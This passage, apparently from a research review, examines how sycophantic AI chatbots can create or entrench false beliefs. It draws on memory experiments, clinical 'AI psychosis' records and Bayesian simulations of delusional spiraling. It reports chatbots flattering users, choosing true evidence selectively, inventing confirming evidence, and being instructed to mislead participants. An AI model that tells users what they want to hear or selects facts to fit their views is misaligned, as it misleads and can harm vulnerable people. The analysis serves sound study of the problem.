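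In one exchange, a participant wasn't sure that any robber had a tattoo. The GPT-4 chatbot replied that this did not match the records and that only a small percentage of people had noticed the tattoo. The participant later reported seeing one, though no robber had a tattoo. The chatbot introduced this belief by contradicting the user, so sycophancy can't explain it.

Participants were also more confident in their false memories after talking to the GPT-4 chatbot than after no interview (1.02 compared with 0.475 on a scale from 0 to 3). They were not significantly more confident than the people who took the survey or used the scripted chatbot, although the generated comments produced more false memories on the same day.

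In *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) tested a less obvious method with 180 participants. After people read an article, a chatbot slipped small pieces of misinformation into a conversation, which increased false memories. According to PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, it also made people less confident in their accurate memories, whereas Chan and colleagues found no such change. The participants had no personal stake in the article and no other source to check it against.

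In both experiments, the researchers set up the chatbots to mislead. The results are good evidence that a conversation can create a false memory, but they don't show how often ordinary chatbots do this.

### More extreme, more certain

Most worries about sycophancy concern beliefs that users bring with them. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the design. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans rated their agreement with gun control and their certainty about it before and after a short chat with GPT-4o. One group used the model without special instructions, another used a version that validated their views, and a third used a version that questioned those views. A control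 group talked to a chatbot about owning dogs and cats, to show whether chatting alone has an effect.

The second experiment (1,019 people) changed the topics to abortion, immigration and universal healthcare, and the model to GPT-5. Sycophantic chatbots made attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable ones did the opposite. The third (1,183 people) separated validation from facts by having some chatbots agree or disagree without giving any facts. One-sided facts caused most of the change in extremity and certainty. Validation mainly made the chats more enjoyable. A rule about comparison conversations therefore has to cover selective use of facts as well as false statements.

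The experiments are weaker evidence about false beliefs, because support for gun control is not true or false in the way that "the robber had a tattoo" is, and people can become more certain for good reasons. After sycophantic chats, people also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. This is better evidence of false belief, because a short chat is unlikely to have made them more intelligent, so at least some of the increase was probably error.

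### Being in the right

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied how people judge their own part in a quarrel in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. Their preprint had two experiments with people, and the journal version (Cheng and colleagues, 2026) added a third, for a total of 2,405 participants.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined being someone whom users of a Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong. Participants didn't know about that verdict, and they read a reply that either took the person's side or agreed with the forum. In the other experiment, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight rounds. Everyone then used seven-point scales to rate how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair things. The table shows the estimated difference between participants who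 received sycophantic responses and those who received non-sycophantic ones.

| Experiment | Participants | Being in the right | Willingness to repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imagined quarrel, varying the tone of the reply | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined quarrel, varying whether the reply seemed to come from an AI or a person | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Own quarrel, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

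The effects showed up in behaviour too. In messages to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of the non-sycophantic group apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of the sycophantic group.

The non-sycophantic chatbot in the live chat was a harsh comparison, with instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The one-point gap could therefore mean that agreement raised people's ratings, that disapproval lowered them, or both. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral baseline, and add that readers often took "neutral" replies as agreement. Their results show that the two chatbots left people with different beliefs, but not that the sycophantic one left people worse off than having no chatbot would have.

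It is also less clear whether the beliefs in the live chat were false. The imagined quarrels came with a verdict from the forum, but the researchers chose ambiguous situations for the real ones. Nobody established who was right in those, so some participants who felt more justified may have been justified.

Cheng and colleagues also found that participants' belief about whether the reply came from an AI or a person made no significant difference to these judgements. So compared with the same words from a friend, the chatbot's effect is roughly zero. But a friend might not have used the same words. Across 11 models, AI systems affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. For someone choosing between asking a chatbot and asking a friend, the relevant comparison is between the advice each would actually give.

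### A comparison with no chat

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, included the group that Cheng and colleagues lacked. They gave 1,500 people decisions drawn from 30 tasks, such as investing money, forecasting the stock market and sharing money with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Before making a final choice, they had no chat, a chat with an ordinary chatbot, or a chat with one instructed to be more sycophantic.

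The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Even so, people who started on opposite sides ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than without a chat. On tasks with a correct answer, accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations. The extra-sycophantic chatbot brought people together less, but it did not leave them significantly further apart than no chat did. Most of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected the ordinary chatbot to push people apart.

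Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that users expect some flattery and discount it, while still learning from the information in the replies. Users tend to be misled when a chatbot is more sycophantic than they are used to, or when they don't realise it is sycophantic. This explanation fits their finding that AI advice narrowed the gap between opposite-leaning participants more among those who used AI at least weekly.

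The result is compatible with those of Rathje and Cheng, because a sycophantic chatbot can leave users better informed than no chatbot but worse informed than an honest one. In the supplement example, the user's confidence might fall from 30% to 25% when an accurate assistant would have brought it down to 10%. Conlon and Schwardmann also point out that Rathje and colleagues found no effect on political attitudes from standard models, only from some models with special instructions.

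This is good evidence against the idea that ordinary sycophancy usually makes people's decisions worse. It is weaker evidence about rare, serious cases. A few of the 1,500 people could have been badly misled without changing the average much, and economic decisions in an experiment are unlike weeks of conversation about a personal discovery or a dead relative.

### Users who steer

Some users push the chatbot towards the answer they want. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) gives the example of asking whether movies are getting longer, "or is it just me?" The chatbot is likely to say yes, and is also likely to say yes if the user asks whether they are getting shorter.

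A false belief is not necessarily an ordinary user error just because the user asked a leading question. If the user would have dropped the idea after an accurate answer to the same question, the belief depended on the chatbot's agreement. To find the user's contribution, we can keep the same chatbot and make the question neutral. Both contributions may be large, because a leading question does little harm unless the chatbot goes along with it. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) used a statistical model of chat logs and also found that users and chatbots influenced each other.

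A more determined user would reject the accurate answer and rephrase the question until they got a reply they agreed with, or would switch to another chatbot. Replacing one answer would then make almost no difference. The comparison has to let the user respond to the new answer as they really would have, and this user's wish to hear "yes" would explain more of the false belief than any particular reply would.

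Some evidence about how common this might be comes from studies of which chatbots people prefer. Rathje and colleagues found that people consistently chose sycophantic chatbots over disagreeable ones. But participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment found the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and were slightly less willing to use it again. People seem to prefer agreement to contradiction, but not to want as much agreement as possible.

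### Would the delusion have arisen anyway?

The hardest cases for the origin criterion are delusions in people who may already have been ill. On one view, the illness would have come anyway, and the chatbot only supplied what the delusion was about. People had delusions about technology long before chatbots. *Machine madness* (Caldwell and Ho, 2025) describes a patient with AI psychosis and substance-induced psychosis at the same time, and observes that delusions often reflect the themes of the wider society. If this view is right, chatbots change what delusions are about, but not how many people have them.

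A single case can rarely show whether a false belief came from the conversation, because nobody can observe what the person would have believed without the chatbot. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient with new-onset psychosis associated with a chatbot. She was a 26-year-old medical professional who understood how the technology worked and had never had psychosis before, according to PsyPost's *Harrowing case report details a psychotic resurrection delusion*. She also had depression, anxiety and ADHD, took antidepressants and stimulants, and had a family history of mental health problems. Pierre and colleagues leave open whether the chatbot induced the psychosis or made it worse.

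A vulnerable person might not have become ill without the chat. Hudon and Stip (2025), in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or "AI Psychosis"*, use the stress-vulnerability model, in which psychosis develops when stress exceeds what a vulnerable person can handle. They suggest that chatbots could add to the stress by disturbing sleep, replacing human company and validating strange ideas at any hour. They make no causal claims. Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis* similarly compares chatbot use with triggers such as a strong drug or a bereavement. If both the vulnerability and the trigger were necessary, the psychosis would not have happened when it did without the chat, so the chat would meet the origin criterion.

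Even if chatbots only supply the subject of a delusion, the resulting belief can still come from the conversation. The origin criterion applies to a particular belief, and an illness can produce many different ones. If someone would have become psychotic anyway, but only believes that a chatbot is conscious because of what it wrote, that belief came from the conversation even though the illness didn't. This may matter little to a doctor if another delusion would have taken its place, but it matters more if the belief led to something dangerous that the other delusion would not have.

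The best clinical data so far come from Vanderbilt University Medical Center, where Bergson and colleagues searched the records of 215,712 people who received mental health care between December 2022 and April 2026. *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (Psychiatric News, 2026) and *Пациенты с ИИ-психозом чаще всего испытывали психоз впервые* (Лищук, 2026) summarise the results, which appeared in *JAMA Psychiatry* in October 2026. The team found 73 patients with psychotic disorders whose notes mentioned AI, and sorted them into three groups.

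| Group | Patients | In their first episode of psychosis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI psychosis: chatbot use made symptoms worse | 28 | 61% |
| Delusions about AI, with no recorded chatbot use | 28 | 29% |
| Neutral chatbot use, such as looking up recipes | 17 | 18% |

A first recorded episode can begin before the chatbot has any influence, so the 61% figure does not rule out that the illness was already there. The team also classified the chatbot's role in the 28 cases of AI psychosis. The chatbot amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases, was the object of the delusion in six, was a catalyst that brought on new symptoms in three, and was a co-author of harmful ideas in one. Since 17 of the 28 patients were in their first episode and 18 had amplified symptoms, at least seven were in both groups. Those seven or more patients had symptoms before the chatbot affected them, even though doctors had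 not recorded an earlier episode of psychosis.

The 28 patients with delusions about AI and no recorded chatbot use support the claim about subject matter, since AI can evidently become the theme of a delusion without a conversation. The conversations may still have made a difference to the other 28 patients, and the team judged that they had.

That judgement is also the main weakness of the data as a test. The AI psychosis group consisted of patients whose notes indicated that chatbot use had made their symptoms worse, so the group can't provide independent evidence that it did. The rating system had not been clinically validated, and all the patients came from one centre. Patients with AI psychosis were also younger than the others, which could explain part of the difference in first episodes.

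Twenty-four of the 28 cases came after the May 2024 release of GPT-4o, a model with a reputation for sycophancy. That period covers a little over half of the study, so about 16 cases would have fallen in it if they were evenly spread. Sycophancy might explain the excess, but more people also started using chatbots over the same period, and more doctors probably started asking about them.

The records best fit the view that chatbots more often strengthen a developing illness than start one. Of the three patterns, most of the Vanderbilt cases would count as strengthening and a few as possible introduction. PsyPost's *AI and mental health* describes a similar search of psychiatric records in the Central Denmark Region, which also linked ChatGPT use to worsening symptoms.

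Counting first episodes of psychosis across the population would be a better test than sorting patients by the role of the chatbot. If chatbots only supply the subject of delusions, about as many people should develop psychosis as chatbot use grows, but more of their delusions should involve AI. If chatbots also trigger illness, heavy users should have more first episodes, or earlier ones, than otherwise similar people. For individual patients, it would help to know where the delusion first appeared. The University of California, San Francisco's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* reports that researchers there and at Stanford plan to compare patients' chat logs with their medical histories. A delusion that appears in the medical notes before it appears in the chat can't have started there, although the chat may still have strengthened it.

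## Can a careful user be led to a false belief without making an error?

Two analyses from 2026 each describe a user who draws the right conclusion from every reply, given what the user assumes about the chatbot, and who still becomes confident of something false. These analyses count against the view that people who reason well have little to fear from a chatbot. They also count against using mistakes in reasoning to identify ordinary user error, even though such mistakes are easier to find and the origin criterion is hard to apply to a single user.

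Both analyses use Bayes' rule as the standard of good reasoning. Under this rule, a user who sees new evidence multiplies the odds on a claim by how many times as likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A user who gives a claim a 50% chance has odds of 1 to 1. Evidence that is 1.5 times as likely if the claim is true moves the odds to 1.5 to 1, which is 60%.

### Examples that follow the user's guess

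In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Princeton researchers Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths treat sycophancy as biased sampling. The user tells the chatbot what they think, and the chatbot supplies the kind of examples one would expect if the user were right. The user takes them as a fair sample of the world.

In the derivation, *h* stands for any hypothesis, *d*₀ for what the user has already seen, and *p*(*h* | *d*₀) for the user's confidence in *h*.

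1. The user states a guess, *g*. The chance that they state a particular hypothesis equals their confidence in it.
2. The chatbot produces an example, *d*₁, drawn from *p*(*d* | *g*), the examples that are typical if the guess is right.
3. The user treats *d*₁ as independent evidence. Their new confidence in *h* is *p*(*d*₁ | *h*) *p*(*h* | *d*₀), divided by the sum of the same product over all hypotheses.
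4. To find the average result, we weight each possible outcome by the chance that the user sees that example. This chance is the sum of *p*(*d*₁ | *g*) *p*(*g* | *d*₀) over all guesses, which is the same sum that the user divided by in step 3, so the two cancel. That leaves *p*(*d*₁ | *h*) *p*(*h* | *d*₀), added up over all possible examples. Since the probabilities of all examples under *h* add up to 1, the total is *p*(*h* | *d*₀).

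Average confidence in each hypothesis, including the true one, is therefore the same after the reply as before it. The same argument applies to each later round.

Individual users' confidence does change. Suppose 100 users are each 70% confident of a false claim and 30% confident of the true one. Examples that favour the false claim would turn up 60% of the time if it were true and 40% of the time if it were not. Seventy users state the false claim, and 42 of them get an example that favours it. Thirty state the true claim, and 12 of them get an example that favours the false one. Those 54 users rise to 78% confidence in the false claim and the other 46 fall to 61%, so the average is still 70%.

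If the exchange goes on long enough, about 70 of the 100 users become almost certain of the false claim and about 30 of the true one. A chatbot that ignored their guesses and drew its examples from the world would have led nearly all of them to the true claim, because that claim predicts real examples best. The users only have to be wrong about where the examples come from for this to happen, even if they are free of confirmation bias and wishful thinking.

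### Three numbers and a hidden rule

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea with a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. As *Failing to Falsify* (2026) describes the original, 29 people saw the numbers 2-4-6 and proposed other triples to find the hidden rule behind them. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Six people got it right on their first announced answer, and 21 got it right eventually. People tend to propose triples that fit their guess, such as 8-10-12 for "even numbers that go up by two". This is often a sensible way to test an idea, but it can't show that a guess is too narrow.

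In the new version, the rule was that all three numbers must be even. In each of three rounds, the 557 participants saw a triple, guessed the rule, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be correct. Everyone saw 2-4-6 first, and a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 chose the other two triples. The table shows how often people found the rule with each of five chatbots.

| Chatbot | What it supplied | Found the rule |
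| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | Triples from a fixed list of random even numbers | 29.5% |
| Disconfirming | Triples that obeyed the rule but broke the user's guess | 14.1% |
| Agreeable | Enthusiastic praise, with no instructions about triples | 11.8% |
| Confirming | Triples that fitted both the rule and the user's guess | 8.4% |
| Default | Whatever the model produced when asked to run the game | 5.9% |

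Confidence moved in the opposite direction from discovery. Between the first and last rounds, it rose by 9.5 points with the confirming chatbot and 5.4 with the default one. It fell by 20.6 points with the disconfirming chatbot and by 56.8 with the random one, whose users were the most likely to find the rule.

The participants who missed the rule were not necessarily careless. With numbers up to 100, there are 125,000 triples of even numbers, but only 48 that go up by two. If the chatbot had picked at random from the triples that fit its rule, 8-10-12 would be about 2,600 times as likely under "even numbers that go up by two" as under "even numbers". Someone who thought the chatbot picked this way would be right to prefer the narrower rule. The confirming chatbot's triples all obeyed the real rule, so it misled people without giving a false example.

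Some of the comparisons are weaker than the headline result. The most direct test of the theory compared the confirming and disconfirming chatbots, and the confirming chatbot's discovery rate was not significantly lower (*p* = 0.143). The default chatbot's rate was significantly lower than the disconfirming chatbot's only on a one-sided test (*p* = 0.043), and the 95% interval for the difference just includes zero. The fivefold gap between random and default came from an exploratory analysis but was highly significant (*p* < 0.001), and the differences in confidence were also clear.

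The default and confirming chatbots did not differ significantly in discovery (*p* = 0.686) or confidence (*p* = 0.159). Batista and Griffiths go further and call them statistically equivalent, but their margin for discovery was 11.9 percentage points, wide enough to include a chatbot with three times the default's discovery rate. They also treat the 8.2-point gap between the default and disconfirming chatbots as a real difference, though it is smaller than that margin. It's safer to conclude that the default chatbot did badly than that it worked the same way as the confirming one.

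Dropout was also uneven, with 16.1% of participants who used the random chatbot giving no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those who used the confirming one. People who were frustrated by random triples may have left, which would make the random group's results look better than they were. If 16.1% of that group also gave no final rule, and none of them would have found the correct one, the discovery rate would fall from 29.5% to about 25%, still four times the default chatbot's rate. Dropout is therefore a poor explanation for the gap in discovery, though it makes the size of the drop in confidence less certain.

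### From 50% to 99% in twelve reports

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated longer conversations. They use "delusional spiral" for a run of exchanges in which confidence in a false belief keeps growing. It is a research label and not a diagnosis. In their example, a user is unsure whether vaccines are safe, which they are, and each round of conversation has four steps:

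1. The user states an opinion, with a probability that matches their belief. Someone who is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot receives two pieces of evidence, such as the result of a study and a news report about a child's reaction to a flu shot. Each has a 60% chance of pointing to safety and a 40% chance of pointing to danger. If vaccines were dangerous, these chances would be reversed.
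3. The chatbot reports one piece of evidence. An impartial reply picks one at random and reports it accurately. A sycophantic reply gives whatever best supports the opinion the user has just stated, even if the chatbot has to invent it.
4. The user updates their belief by Bayes' rule, and the next round begins.

The sycophancy rate, π, is the probability that a given reply is sycophantic. A catastrophic spiral occurs if the user reaches at least 99% confidence in the false claim within 100 rounds. Chandra and colleagues started every user at 50% confidence and ran 10,000 conversations at each of 11 sycophancy rates from 0 to 1.

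An unsuspecting user thinks every reply is impartial. To this user, a report of danger is 1.5 times as likely if vaccines are dangerous as if they are safe (60% divided by 40%), so it multiplies the odds of danger by 1.5, and a report of safety divides them by 1.5. The total change in the odds therefore depends only on the number of reports of danger minus the number of reports of safety.

| Net reports of danger | Odds that vaccines are dangerous | Confidence |
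| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 2.25 to 1 | 69.2% |
| 4 | 5.1 to 1 | 83.5% |
| 8 | 25.6 to 1 | 96.2% |
| 11 | 86.5 to 1 | 98.9% |
| 12 | 129.7 to 1 | 99.2% |

A careful user will reach the false belief if the reports supporting it ever outnumber those pointing to safety by 12. This rarely happens with an impartial chatbot, because 60% of its reports point to safety. By the standard formula for a random walk, the chance of it ever happening is (40/60)¹², or about 0.8%.

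With a fully sycophantic chatbot, each new report depends on what the user says, which in turn depends on the reports so far. One early report of danger makes the user 60% likely to voice that opinion in the next round, which makes another such report 60% likely. Half of the simulated users ended up almost certain of the false claim, and which users did so depended on the opinion they happened to state early on. In Konigsberg's own run of the model, described in *The Sycophancy Externality* (2026), 44.5% of unsuspecting users were at least 99% sure of the false claim after 50 rounds at a sycophancy rate of 0.8.

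Even a sycophancy rate of 0.1 produced significantly more catastrophic spirals than an impartial chatbot. To separate the effect of sycophancy from that of unreliability, Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that invented reports at random, regardless of what the user had said. It also caused spirals, but the sycophantic chatbot caused more at every rate above zero because its replies depended on the user's opinion.

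Chandra and colleagues suggest 50% to 70% as a rough sycophancy rate for real models, based on tests by Fanous and others. That range is probably too high for a chatbot that invents evidence. In the same tests, which Batista and Griffiths also cite, models behaved sycophantically in 58.2% of cases but changed a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7%. The rates on the chart are not forecasts for a particular product.

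### Misleading with true reports

In a simulation by Chandra and colleagues, preventing a sycophantic chatbot from making things up made spirals less common but did not eliminate the effect of sycophancy. The chatbot could report only real evidence, but it could choose which piece to report. Spirals still increased with the sycophancy rate, and the increase was significant even at a rate of 0.1.

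The chatbot has two pieces of evidence in each round, and there is a 64% chance that at least one of them points to danger. If the user says that vaccines are dangerous, a fully sycophantic chatbot can therefore support them with a true report 64% of the time, compared with 40% for an impartial one. If the user says that vaccines are safe, the sycophantic chatbot reports danger only when both pieces of evidence point that way, which happens 16% of the time.

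For a user who is 50% confident that vaccines are dangerous, these figures average out at 40%, the same as for an impartial chatbot. Once the user's confidence passes about 71%, most of the reports they receive will point to danger. A user can pass that level through bad luck, because receiving three more reports that point to danger than to safety raises their confidence from 50% to 77%. Under these settings, and with no limit on the number of rounds, roughly 15% of users would eventually reach 99% confidence in the false claim, even though everything they read was true.

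People have long misled each other with true statements, a practice known as "paltering". *JANUS* (2026) adapts earlier research on paltering to language models. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) simulated a version modelled on the tobacco industry. Scientists ran honest experiments to find out which of two actions worked better, and a propagandist passed on to policy makers only the genuine results that happened to favour the worse one. In many of the simulations, the scientists settled on the truth while the policy makers became nearly certain of the falsehood.

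The propagandist depended on small studies, which often point the wrong way by chance and so provide many real but misleading results. Large studies provide very few. In the vaccine simulation, every report is a single weak observation with a 40% chance of pointing the wrong way, but a chatbot discussing a question that several large trials have settled would have much less to select from. The model fits personal questions better. Someone who wonders whether their colleagues secretly admire them has only small, ambiguous incidents to go on, and a chatbot could honestly emphasise the flattering ones.

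### Users who expect flattery

Another remedy is to tell users about sycophancy. Chandra and colleagues simulated an informed user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic but doesn't know how often. This user starts by treating every rate of sycophancy from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and uses each reply to update both their belief about vaccines and their estimate of the rate. If they voice different opinions and the chatbot supports each one, they infer that sycophancy is the best explanation and start to discount its replies.

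Catastrophic spirals were much rarer among informed users. The marketing news site PPC Land notes that the chart for informed users runs only to 1.5%, while the one for unsuspecting users runs to 60%. At sycophancy rates from 0.1 to 0.5, the chatbot still caused significantly more spirals than an impartial one. The number of spirals fell from 0.6 upwards because constant agreement is easy to detect, so informed users were most vulnerable to a chatbot that was honest often enough to seem worth listening to.

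When the chatbot could report only true evidence, informed users lost this protection at high sycophancy rates. Spirals among them kept becoming more common as the sycophancy rate rose, and the truthful chatbot misled them more often than the one that made things up. Chandra and colleagues think this is because selected truths are harder to detect statistically than inventions. Restricting a chatbot to true evidence can therefore help unsuspecting users but make flattery harder for informed users to notice, although the rates of spiraling were low in both cases.

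Someone who starts at 50%, reasons correctly, and has accurate assumptions about how the chatbot behaves can reach 99% confidence in a false claim in at most about 1 in 99 conversations. If it happened more often, more than 1% of the claims they were 99% sure of would be false, which would mean their assumptions were inaccurate. For the informed user, this limit applies to the average over all the sycophancy rates they considered possible. The phrase "even in ideal Bayesians" in the paper's title therefore covers two very different results. Unsuspecting users went wrong up to half the time because they misunderstood how the chatbot behaves, while users with realistic assumptions went wrong at about the low rate expected of good reasoners.

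Konigsberg also found that fewer than 0.2% of informed users became deluded at any sycophancy rate, but argues that they still pass a bias on to others. He added a listener who talks to the user after the chat. At a sycophancy rate of 0.8, the listener's confidence in the truth after talking to an informed user was 9.4 percentage points lower than if the user had talked to an impartial chatbot. The gap was 9.8 points for unsuspecting users.

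A simpler explanation is that the informed user has little to pass on. A user who has talked to an impartial chatbot knows that vaccines are safe and can tell the listener so. After a very sycophantic chat, the informed user has discounted most of the replies and still has only about 50% confidence that vaccines are safe. The listener then doesn't learn the truth, mainly because the user doesn't know it. Measured against an impartial chatbot, ignorance and false belief both appear as lower confidence in the truth, so that comparison alone can't tell them apart.

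Real people may not use a warning as well as the simulated user does. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot instructed to treat their actions as reasonable and justified. Some saw a banner throughout the chat saying that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. For others, the banner added that this harms relationships and well-being. Both banners lowered trust in the chatbot, but neither significantly changed how right people thought they had been or how willing they were to repair the relationship.

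This result is less conclusive than the title suggests. Before the experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues chose 0.15 standard deviations as the smallest effect of interest. Their 95% intervals for how right people felt include reductions of 0.19 and 0.20 under the two banners, so the experiment can't rule out a small benefit. The participants also had little chance to do what the simulated user does, because people describing their own quarrel don't usually switch sides partway through to check whether the chatbot will agree with the other side too.

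Conlon and Schwardmann's participants seemed to discount flattery, and the transcripts suggest another reason why spirals may be less common than in the simulations. The ordinary chatbot favoured the user's side, but 38% of the considerations it raised went against that side. Even the version told to be more sycophantic raised opposing considerations 23% of the time. In the vaccine simulation, a sycophantic reply contains only one report, so it cannot present both sides.

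The researchers also sent the experiment's opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. Every model favoured the user's side on average, with no significant trend in either direction after 2024. A user who has learned to expect some flattery from one chatbot will therefore be roughly right to expect the same from another.

### How far the models apply to real users

The simulated user chooses between two claims and starts out 50% confident in each. Few people start at 50% on the beliefs that worry clinicians, such as being trapped in a false universe. Someone who gives an idea a 1% chance would need 23 net confirmations to reach 99% confidence, and would be very unlikely to get them. In the simulation, this user would state the sensible view 99% of the time and a sycophantic chatbot would confirm it, so sycophancy would almost always make the user more certain of the truth.

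An outlandish belief needs something else to become established. One possibility is that people bring up an idea far more often than their belief in it would suggest, because it's exciting or frightening. A user who gives the idea a 1% chance but raises it in every message would get a confirmation every time, and 23 confirmations would be enough. The simulation leaves this out because it ties what users say to what they believe. It also treats any evidence against one claim as evidence for the other, while real users can think of a third explanation, such as that the headlines are about a different vaccine.

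In both analyses, the user has no source of evidence besides the AI. In the propaganda simulation, policy makers who listened to more scientists were harder to deceive, and users who consult outside sources should be too. How much this helps depends on the quality of the outside evidence. If it is as weak as the reports in the vaccine simulation, each honest report moves the user only slightly towards the truth on average, because 40% of them support the wrong conclusion. It would take about five to cancel one invented confirmation. A doctor's opinion or a large trial would count for much more than five such reports.

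Users who check surprising answers and accept expected ones, a seemingly efficient habit, are least likely to catch errors that agree with what they already believe. In *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, Cheng and Reshidi (2026) model a company that wants its chatbot to look as reliable as advertised to users who can't judge its reliability themselves. If users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than unsurprising ones, the company does best with a chatbot that is sycophantic in at least some of its answers. The result is theoretical and assumes that the company plans strategically, but the checking habit is familiar.

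Low stakes limit the number experiment in particular. Participants earned $1.10, half of them finished within about five and a half minutes, and the rule they were trying to find, "even numbers", had no bearing on their lives. Batista and Griffiths point out that people hold political and personal beliefs more firmly, which might make those beliefs harder to shift, but that chatbots may also be more reluctant to contradict users on such subjects.

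### Is trusting the source the error?

Both analyses face a more basic objection. The unsuspecting user assumes that the chatbot's replies don't depend on what the user has said. That assumption is false, so perhaps the user did make an error before the reasoning began.

Probability theory gives this objection some support. *Updating Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014) distinguishes learning that something is true from being told it. Its best-known example is the Monty Hall puzzle. A contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens a different door to show a goat and offers the contestant a chance to switch. Switching wins two times out of three, but many people think the two closed doors are equally likely to hide the car. Their mistake is to consider only the goat behind the open door and ignore how the host chose that door.

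The same applies to a chatbot's report that a child had a severe reaction to a flu shot. The user learns that the reaction happened, and also that the chatbot selected it after the user expressed doubts about vaccines. A user who considers only the reaction reasons like the contestant who sees no point in switching. Grünwald and Halpern show that ignoring the selection is safe only if the source is equally likely to give the report in every situation where it would be true, which is rarely the case.

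But the contestant can work out the host's rule from the description of the game, while the user has no similar description of the chatbot. Grünwald and Halpern note that it is often unclear what else a source might have said, or when, and that people may not realise this question matters until they have heard the answer. We also have to take most sources partly on trust, because checking how every doctor, newspaper and reference book selects its facts would leave no time to learn from them.

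Whether a user was careless to trust a chatbot depends on what they had reason to suspect. A user who has seen it support both sides of a question has good evidence that it isn't impartial, and ignoring that would be a mistake. A new user has much less evidence, and the replies themselves may not help them judge whether to trust it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI assistants argued for answers that researchers had assigned to them, and were no more persuasive when the answer was true than when it was false.

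If we still call the assumption an error, the user has two false beliefs, one about the chatbot and one about vaccines. The belief about the chatbot may well be an ordinary user error that comes from not knowing how these systems work. But by the origin criterion, the belief about vaccines came from the conversation, because an impartial chatbot would have led nearly all of the same trusting users to the truth. The user's ignorance may have made them easier to mislead, but it doesn't fully explain their belief about vaccines.

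We therefore can't tell the two kinds of false belief apart by whether the user reasoned badly. In the overnight report example, all three users thought the chatbot was working, and each reasoned sensibly from what they took the reply to mean. Only the user who received three false confirmations had an interaction-induced belief. Conversely, a user who concludes from a single compliment that they are a genius has reasoned badly, but the belief still came from the conversation if an honest reply would have prevented it.

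The two analyses do suggest a more useful check, which is whether the evidence in the replies depended on the opinion the user expressed. An investigator can reverse the user's question, as in the earlier check for sycophancy, and compare which facts appear each time. This also helps detect selective truth, because a fair selection of facts should not change with the user's opinion. However, the test won't catch every one-sided answer. A chatbot that gave every user the same ten favourable studies of a supplement, and left out the unfavourable ones, would pass it.

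## What does repetition do to a false belief?

The user waiting for the overnight report may be surer that it is coming after the third confirmation than after the first. Entrenchment can be a rise in confidence without new independent evidence or a rise in resistance to correction. After a first false reply, a user may read the same claim again, get new evidence for it, or draw further conclusions from it, but only new evidence is a good reason to become more confident.

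Whether a second "yes" counts as new evidence depends on how it came about. If a colleague looked at the draft each time the user asked, three yeses would be three observations. The chatbot had no draft to check. It generates each reply from the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies, so the second and third yes may be little more than copies of the first.

Suppose the user is 50% confident that the work is under way, and someone who has checked is four times as likely to say "yes" when it is as when it isn't. One "yes" raises the user's confidence to 80%, and three independent ones raise it to 98%. If the last two only copy the first, the user should stay at 80%, but a user who counts all three gains another 18 points from repetition alone.

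The user may also draw further conclusions from the belief. If they think the report will be ready by morning, they may conclude that nobody else needs to collect the figures and that the nine o'clock meeting can go ahead. Neither conclusion appeared in the chatbot's replies.

### The illusory truth effect

People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have met it before. *Frequency and the conference of referential validity* (Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino, 1977) was the first paper to report this, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Students rated how certain they were that each of 60 plausible but obscure statements was true or false, on three occasions two weeks apart. Ratings rose for the statements that appeared every time, whether those were true or false. One of the false ones was that the capybara, a rodent, is the largest marsupial.

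*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. It estimated the average effect of repetition on how true a statement seems at 0.37 standard deviations, with a 95% interval of 0.30 to 0.44. The estimate is corrected for small studies with suspiciously large effects. The correction was needed because 96% of the studies in an earlier review had significant results, which suggests that many studies without significant results went unpublished.

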